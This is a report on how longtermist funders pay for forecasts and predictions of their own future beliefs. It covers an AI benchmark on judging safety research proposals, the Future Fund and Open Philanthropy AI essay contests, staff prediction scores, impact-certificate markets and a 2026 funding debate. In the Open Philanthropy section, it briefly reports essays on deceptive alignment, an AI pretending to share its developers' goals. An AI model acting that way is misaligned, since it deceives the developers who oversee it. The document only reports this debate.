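Predicting an expert's verdict on a document is a simpler task that researchers can already test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models to predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in answer to research questions, many of which it had derived from 93 proposals by people. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The estimated agreement between researchers was only 53% before the discussion, and 68% after it for judgments they felt strongly about. Some of the initial disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

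If two experienced researchers often disagree on a first reading, then a forecaster paid to predict a single judge's verdict is predicting something that depends partly on luck. Letting the judge discuss the question with a colleague before deciding should make the verdict more predictable, though not necessarily more correct.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly held judgments in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the recorded preference on these pairs 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

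The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The margin of error was about ten percentage points, so this is weak evidence of skill. Almost all the other models were within two standard deviations of chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests for AI agents. The benchmark left out close calls, on which models would probably have done even worse.

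Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are part of the 92, it chose correctly on only about four of the remaining 18, in which the proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that this is because models focus too much on how well a proposal answers the question they are given, when a proposal can answer it exactly and still not be worth a year of work.

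Baig and colleagues take the 69% as a sign that future models could close the gap with researchers. They caution that 92 pairs are too few to say much about which models are better. Neither the models nor the researchers had much chance to investigate. One reader of the results estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought both sides could do better with more time.

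A larger benchmark would make small improvements easier to detect. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from submissions to the ICLR conference and labelled with reviewers' soundness scores. With that many independent judgments, the margin of error would be about three points instead of ten. But the reviewers had read the finished papers, including the results, so a model given only the proposal has to predict a verdict based on evidence it doesn't have.

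## Longtermist funders: predicting and paying for changes in their own beliefs

Longtermist funders give mainly to improve humanity's long-run future, so many of their grants depend on credences that nobody can check for decades. Suppose a foundation is considering a $1 million grant to prepare for engineered pandemics. The grant is worth making if the risk of a catastrophic engineered pandemic this century is at least 10%, but the staff's credence is 6%. A major review of the evidence will appear next year, and they think it has a 20% chance of raising their credence to 18% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 3%.

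The average of their possible future credences is 0.20 × 18% + 0.80 × 3%, or 6%. That is already their current credence, so a forecast of the average gives them no reason to change their decision. If they had to decide today and could never return to the question, they should turn the grant down, however much their credence might change next year.

The spread matters if they can wait. Suppose each percentage point of risk adds $100,000 to the grant's benefits, which equal its cost at 10% risk. The table shows the benefits minus the cost.

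| Decision | Credence rises to 18% | Credence falls to 3% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the grant now | +$800,000 | −$700,000 | −$400,000 |
| Never make it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the review, then decide | +$800,000 | 0 | +$160,000 |

Waiting usually makes the grant less effective, too. If the preparations would do 20% less good after a year's delay, the gain from making the grant at 18% falls to $440,000 and the value of waiting to $88,000. If the delay would eliminate more than 44% of the benefits, waiting is worth nothing.

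The foundation may also have to pay to keep the option open. If the only team that can do the work is about to split up, the foundation could reasonably spend up to $88,000 to keep it together until the review appears. If the team is secure but nobody will write the review without funding, the foundation could spend the same amount on the review. If the review is coming anyway, paying for it makes sense only if that makes it appear sooner. Having it now instead of next year would be worth up to $72,000.

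So the foundation needs to forecast the chance that its credence will pass 10% and its average credence if that happens. Before subtracting any cost of delay, the value of waiting is the chance of passing the threshold, times the average number of percentage points above it, times the value of each point. Here that is 0.20 × 8 × $100,000, or $160,000.

The staff can learn a lot from evidence that is useless for this decision. Suppose another study has about a 66% chance of raising their credence to 9% and a 34% chance of lowering it to 0.1%. This study would score 10.5% of the maximum on the entropy measure that researchers used for conditional trees, close to the review's 11.0%. But the foundation would turn the grant down whatever the study found.

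A forecast of the average credence can matter when it comes from outsiders who disagree with the staff. If the outsiders give the review a 50% chance of raising the credence to 18%, they expect an average of 10.5%, just above the threshold. If they persuade the staff, making the grant now becomes $50,000 better than never making it. Waiting for the review would still be better, at $400,000 before any cost of delay.

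### The Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a longtermist funder backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered large prizes for essays that changed its mind about AI. Nick Beckstead, who announced the competition, wrote that better answers could change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. The probability estimates the fund published were Beckstead's own.

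| Claim | Credence | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI is developed by 2070, loss of control over it causes an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by the start of 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by the start of 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

The fund set the thresholds far from its current credences because large changes would have clearer consequences for its work and be easier to recognise. In the pandemic grant example, a move from 6% to 9% would change nothing.

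An entrant could also win $200,000 without moving a credence past a threshold, by writing the new standard reference on one of the questions or the standard critique of the fund's position. The fund guaranteed $50,000 each for the three most informative essays and $15,000 each for at least three more, for a total of at least $195,000.

The fund judged the entries itself because it wanted to know what would change its own decisions. Beckstead recognised that entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake. As a check, Good Judgment Inc would select a panel of superforecasters to review some of the most popular entries independently. If the panel thought an essay deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund had refused it, the fund would pay the entrant at least $200,000, but it wouldn't have to change its credence or its grants.

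The thresholds gave sceptics a better chance than people who thought the fund wasn't worried enough. Suppose the credence of 15% moved in small steps until it reached either 7% or 35%. For a coherent person, the end points, weighted by their probabilities, must average 15%. That requires a 71% chance of reaching 7% first and a 29% chance of reaching 35%. The odds were the same for AGI by 2043. For AGI by 2100, only people arguing for a lower credence could win a threshold prize.

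That may have been sensible for a fund that wanted criticism of its main priority. But the staff had to remember that they were paying for persuasion, and that essayists risked only their time. A trader in a belief-shift market loses money when the judge's credence moves against her bet.

Nobody found out how well the prize would have worked, because FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 and the Future Fund's team resigned. Beckstead wrote in a note added to the announcement that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. No entry can be shown to have changed a Future Fund grant.

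### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, took over the idea. It wrote in its advance notice that it didn't want the work people had already done on their entries to be wasted, but that its contest would have a smaller prize pool, different judges and different conditions for winning.

The 2023 contest asked about AGI by 2043 and about the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. It had no thresholds, and Open Philanthropy would choose the winners by how much their essays informed the thinking of a panel of its employees. An essay could therefore win by giving the panel better reasons for what it already believed, so entrants had less incentive to exaggerate. The drawback is that outsiders can't check whether an essay has informed somebody's thinking, whereas they can check whether a published credence has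 moved from 15% to 7%.

Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports that six of 135 essays won a total of $225,000, less than half of a single threshold prize from the Future Fund. One of the two top prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets were not expecting transformative AI within 30 years. Other winning essays argued that deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends to share its developers' goals, is less than 1% likely by default, and that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe.

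The judges didn't endorse all of these conclusions. They rewarded some essays for clear arguments despite rejecting their conclusions, and Schukraft accepts that another panel could reasonably have picked different winners. The announcement doesn't mention any change in credences or grants.

Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its report on the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Schukraft calls the "best recent challenge" to the funder's views on AI. The tournament's superforecasters thought extinction from AI very unlikely. Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it recommended two grants to the institute, totalling $6.3 million over three years. It has also paid for superforecasters' opinions directly. Its *Good Judgment Inc* page lists $231,000 for a forecasting review on power-seeking AI.

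### Scoring the funder's own predictions

Open Philanthropy also asks its staff to predict how their grants will turn out. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that by March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false. Another 487 were overdue for scoring, often because staff wait until a grant comes up for renewal.

The average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 someone would get by always answering 50%. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project scored about 0.21, though on very different questions.

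Prieto breaks the score down in slides for a workshop that June, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022):

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

The 0.004 is the penalty for poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The 0.037 is the credit for resolution, or how well the predictions separate events that happen from events that don't. The 0.250 is the score for giving every event the same 50%, roughly the share of predictions that came true. A calibrated forecaster who gave half of the events 69% and the other half 31% would have about the same resolution, so the staff's predictions contained some information but not a lot. The staff typically spent seconds or minutes on each prediction.

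The most visible flaw was overconfidence. Events that staff had called more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were only eight such predictions. The broader pattern also points to some overconfidence. In replies to the Effective Altruism Forum post of the results, Prieto reported fitting a line to the calibration data. Perfect calibration would give a slope of 1, and the 95% confidence interval for the fitted slope ran from 0.77 to just under 1.

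These figures are limited evidence about long-range forecasting, since only 13% of the predictions looked four or more years ahead. Those predictions were about as accurate as the others, but staff chose what to predict and may have avoided distant questions that looked hard. Staff also usually scored their own predictions, because the person who made a grant was normally the one in contact with the grantee. Using outside scorers would have raised confidentiality problems and could have strained relations with grantees.

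#### Predictions about later opinions

Some of the predictions were forecasts of future belief. Prieto's examples include an 80% chance that "we will want to renew" a grant, and a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think highly of a grantee's work after two years. Nobody has published the share of predictions that depended on Open Philanthropy's own later judgment. A forum reader suggested sorting the predictions into those about outcomes in the world, changes within the grantee's organisation, and people's opinions. Prieto liked the idea but suspected it would be impossible on a large scale because of how staff phrased their predictions.

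The missing comparison would show whether staff predict their later opinions of grants much better than they predict what grantees will achieve. If they do, their opinions may not be responding enough to the results. A person who has put an 80% chance on renewing a grant may also become reluctant to end it. Organisers could reduce that risk by having a colleague who hasn't seen the prediction decide whether to renew.

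#### Accurate predictions and better grants

Accuracy may also be a poor guide to whether predictions improve grants, because the Brier score doesn't reflect how much depends on each prediction. In the pandemic example, reporting 12% when one believes 6% worsens the expected score by only 0.0036, although it turns a rejected grant into an accepted one. Reporting 60% instead of 50% on whether a grantee will hire two people by June worsens it by 0.01, almost three times as much, but may not change any decision.

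In the slides, Prieto acknowledges this problem and reports that some staff didn't find the predictions valuable, partly because they had so little connection with decisions. No grant can be shown to have changed because of the predictions. When a reader asked how they affected grants, Prieto wasn't sure, but guessed that decision-makers treated them as one piece of evidence among others.

GiveWell, which recommends charities that mostly work on health in poor countries, had a similar experience with the 660 forecasts it made about its grants between 2021 and 2023. It analysed the 198 that had resolved and judged its accuracy reasonable, but concluded that it still had a lot of work to do on its forecasting.

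### Investing in a funder's later verdict

Retroactive funding lets a funder decide what to pay for after the work is done, rather than guess in advance which projects will succeed. An investor pays for a project at the start in return for a share of its impact certificate, which represents credit for what the project achieves. The funder later buys the certificates of projects it considers successful. Suppose a project costs $10,000 and has a 20% chance of success, and a funder will pay $60,000 for its certificate if it succeeds. The expected payment is $12,000, so the project is worth investing in.

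This is easiest when success is visible by the time the funder has to decide. A funder can count vaccinated children, but in 2031 it won't know whether a research project has prevented a catastrophe in 2090. It can only judge how likely that is, so investors in longtermist projects are betting on the funder's later credence.

A certificate's price also can't fall below zero. Suppose a project has an equal chance of doing $100,000 worth of good and $150,000 worth of harm. On average it does $25,000 worth of harm, but an investor who expects $100,000 for success and nothing for failure values the certificate at $50,000. For work on dangerous technologies, a funder would have to announce in advance that it won't reward reckless projects, even if they turn out well.

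#### The 2023 round

The blog Astral Codex Ten and the prediction site Manifold tested the idea in 2023 on 18 small projects related to forecasting. They promised to spend at least $20,000 on certificates about six months later, at prices based on the median valuation of five judges.

Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* reports that investors spent $33,220 and that the judges valued the results at between $21,125 and $31,125, which implies an overall loss of 6% to 36%. At the median valuations, only one project was profitable, a University of Maryland class on rationality and effective altruism that one investor had bought all of for $300 and the judges valued at $7,500. The organisers then paid more than the median for two other projects they especially liked, which made those profitable too, so an investor who had predicted the judges' valuations perfectly would still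 have been wrong about both payouts.

The value of the Maryland class was still a matter of opinion after the class had ended. One judge, the blog's author, tried to estimate how many students would go on to give money or take up useful careers, and arrived at about $100,000, but distrusted this reasoning because it would make education look much better than every other kind of grant. Most of the judges settled on between $5,000 and $10,000. They knew how many students had come, but the value of the class still depended on what those students would do over the next few decades.

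The judges disagreed even more about a project building an impact market for investigative journalism in India. One recommended $50,000 and the others relatively little. The median was $1,000, although the average must have been at least $10,000. The project was unfinished, so the judges had to guess its future much as ordinary grantmakers would. The organisers offered its founder and main investor a choice between $1,000 now and a payment of anything from nothing to $10,000, to be set by a later verdict.

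The organisers were also unimpressed by the investors' choices. The best-funded project received $8,000 to subsidise prediction markets on Polymarket. It went as planned, but the organisers hadn't really wanted it. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news-style site showing prediction-market odds, because its founder had valued it at $20,000. The founder built it anyway, and the judges later valued it at $6,000.

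One of the investments that lost money funded David Rhys Bernard's study of how well people predict the long-run effects of seven randomised trials. Investors put in $3,000 and got $2,000 back. The study collected 25,000 forecasts and found that people strongly overestimate how closely long-run results follow short-run ones. If the same is true of warning signs for AI, forecasters may overestimate how much events before 2030 will help them predict 2100.

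#### Later rounds

In 2024, Manifund, a charity that grew out of Manifold, ran a round with five prospective buyers, including the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Together, the five gave away roughly $5 million to $33 million a year. The buyers agreed to assess each finished project as if it were a grant application that was certain to succeed, and to compare it with their other applications. Their assessments were due in 2025.

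Investors put only about $50,000 into 12 projects. Manifund explains in a review of its work in early 2024 that they were choosing from projects the main grants programme had turned down, after it had given $1.35 million to 33 others. Interest was so weak that Manifund gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest. They and a donor who topped up one volunteer's budget accounted for about $17,000, so around a third of the investment came from people who weren't risking their own money.

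Manifund's two other programmes in that period were no better as tests of investors' judgment. In one, which paid $16,000 to 12 projects for the Manifold community, the best projects had attracted no investment at the start. Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked as well. The other, an essay competition about China, drew no interest from investors. Manifund had also tried to sell certificates in entries to Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, but received few essays and none of the winners. It said it still hadn't found a use for certificates that led to better funding decisions.

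A later retrospective by one of Manifund's founders, *What happened to impact markets?*, accepts that the plan to prove the idea through small tests "didn't pan out". People with the skills of a good early-stage investor are scarce, and in a small market their time costs more than the benefits are worth. The founder still thinks that much larger impact markets could coordinate philanthropy better than any other known system, and that AI might make it cheaper to value unusual projects. Founders of charitable projects could also get many of the benefits by setting up ordinary companies, whose shares investors already understand.

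These rounds funded projects, some of which might not otherwise have happened. But the evidence doesn't show that investors predicted funders' verdicts, even a year or less ahead, well enough to improve on ordinary grants or prizes.

### The argument from lives saved

In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues argue that better forecasts might be worth paying for even if they rarely change a decision, because the stakes are so large. They imagine a policymaker facing a 10% risk that a biological disaster will wipe out humanity by 2100. Ordinary expert advice leads to a policy that lowers the risk to 8%.

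They then suppose that four uses of reciprocal scoring each make the policy more effective. Better forecasts multiply its effect by 1.3, better-chosen cruxes by 1.1, more persuasive explanations by 1.25, and better estimates of what each policy would achieve by 1.2. Together these multiply the effect by about 2.1, so the policy lowers the risk by 4.3 points, to 5.7%, which is 2.3 points lower than with ordinary advice. Multiplying 2.3% by a billion lives gives 23 million expected lives saved.

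Karger and colleagues say that these effect sizes are guesses, and the result is quite sensitive to them. If each of the four improvements were half as large, the extra reduction in risk would be about one percentage point, or ten million lives. But they count only a billion lives in a scenario that would kill everyone, so the stakes are larger than their calculation implies.

The calculation also assumes that the policymaker adopts whatever policy the forecasts favour. If the chance of that were only one in a thousand, the expected benefit would fall to 23,000 lives. That is still a very large benefit for a research project costing a few million dollars. But with a billion lives at stake, almost any activity with a tiny chance of reducing the risk looks worthwhile, including spending the same money on vaccines or protective equipment. A funder needs to know whether forecasting would reduce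 the risk by more than those alternatives, which the calculation doesn't show.

Karger and colleagues recognise that they lack the key quantity, the improvement in policymakers' chances of choosing the right option, which they call the "ultimate elusive metric". This improvement depends on which policies are politically possible and how much a changed forecast would change anyone's opinion of them. Both factors vary from case to case.

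They also offer a rough model of how far ahead to look. A forecast's usefulness is its accuracy, which declines with distance, multiplied by a measure of how much time it leaves people to act. Under their formulas, usefulness peaks about six years ahead if accuracy declines quickly and about 25 years ahead if it declines slowly. They expect the quick feedback from reciprocal scoring to slow the decline, but nobody has tested this over decades. They suggest that longtermists may serve the long run best by relying on good short-run forecasts and treating survival as a series of challenges, each lasting five to ten years.

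### The 2026 dispute over funding

In 2026 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned whether forecasting deserves the philanthropic money it receives. Critics in the discussion mostly accepted forecasting as a method but complained that its supporters had not shown what the money achieved.

One critic argued that the case for forecasting is circular, because forecasters and their allies cite one another on its importance. The critic said supporters must show that forecasts improved policies or career choices in addition to influencing them. The critic also thought that almost all the claimed benefits concerned AI, so funders should compare forecasting with other work on AI safety, where it would face tougher competition for money.

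Josh Rosenberg, chief executive and a co-founder of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied for the other side in a personal capacity. The institute depends on this kind of funding, an interest Rosenberg declared at the start. Rosenberg said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, and had advised senior US national security officials, but most of the details were confidential.

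Rosenberg agreed that funders should compare the institute's work with other spending on AI, and that saying forecasts had informed a decision proved little. The institute shows its confidential case studies to its funders, who assess their value. It also tracks prominent citations. Neither is strong evidence for an outsider, because citations measure attention and a funder that has already paid millions for the research has some reason to judge it favorably. The same worry led the Future Fund to recruit a panel of superforecasters.

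The best public example is Coefficient Giving's call for proposals to build better AI benchmarks. Participants in the 2022 tournament predicted that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, and their disagreements about AI's dangers didn't depend much on those benchmarks. Rosenberg said these findings partly inspired the call. The institute had heard from others that the tournament played a role, and the call cites the tournament.

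Even this doesn't identify a grant that would have gone differently without the forecasts. Coefficient Giving might have issued the call anyway, since people building AI could see that systems were mastering the existing tests. The benchmark predictions were also ordinary forecasts that could soon be checked, so they don't show that a funder benefited from forecasts of what experts or other forecasters would believe.

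Rosenberg argues more generally that governments and philanthropists are spending billions of dollars on AI policy while informed people disagree sharply about what AI will do, so it seems reasonable to spend a very small share of that money on finding out whose predictions to trust. For example, many economists expect AI to have modest effects in the next few years, and some AI researchers think they are badly mistaken. Recording both groups' forecasts now will help governments decide whom to listen to later. Rosenberg compares this work to that of organisations that publish data for everyone, which also has benefits that are widely spread and hard to measure.

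This is a good argument for spending some money, but it doesn't show how much. Rosenberg admitted that the work's impact was far from what its founders had hoped, and that experts and superforecasters had often underestimated progress in AI. Documenting that mistake is useful, but funders would get more from knowing in advance which forecasters to believe. Rosenberg hopes to identify some of those forecasters through the institute's continuing expert panel, and expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper.

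Another reader asked whose job it was to find decisions that forecasts could improve, especially outside AI. Every grant contains an implicit forecast that it will do some good. If charity leaders have never tried to write down the forecasts they need, there may be easy gains left. If they have tried and found nothing useful, that would support the critics.

Funders could find out more by having staff write down, before and after seeing a forecast, whether they intend to make a grant and how large it would be. If funders ordered forecasts for a randomly chosen half of their proposals, they could also check how often staff change their minds without one. Reviewers who didn't know which decisions had changed could later rate the results, at least for grants with results that appear within a few years. If, for example, forecasts changed one decision in twenty and each change was worth $400,000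 on average, a forecast would be worth buying for up to $20,000.
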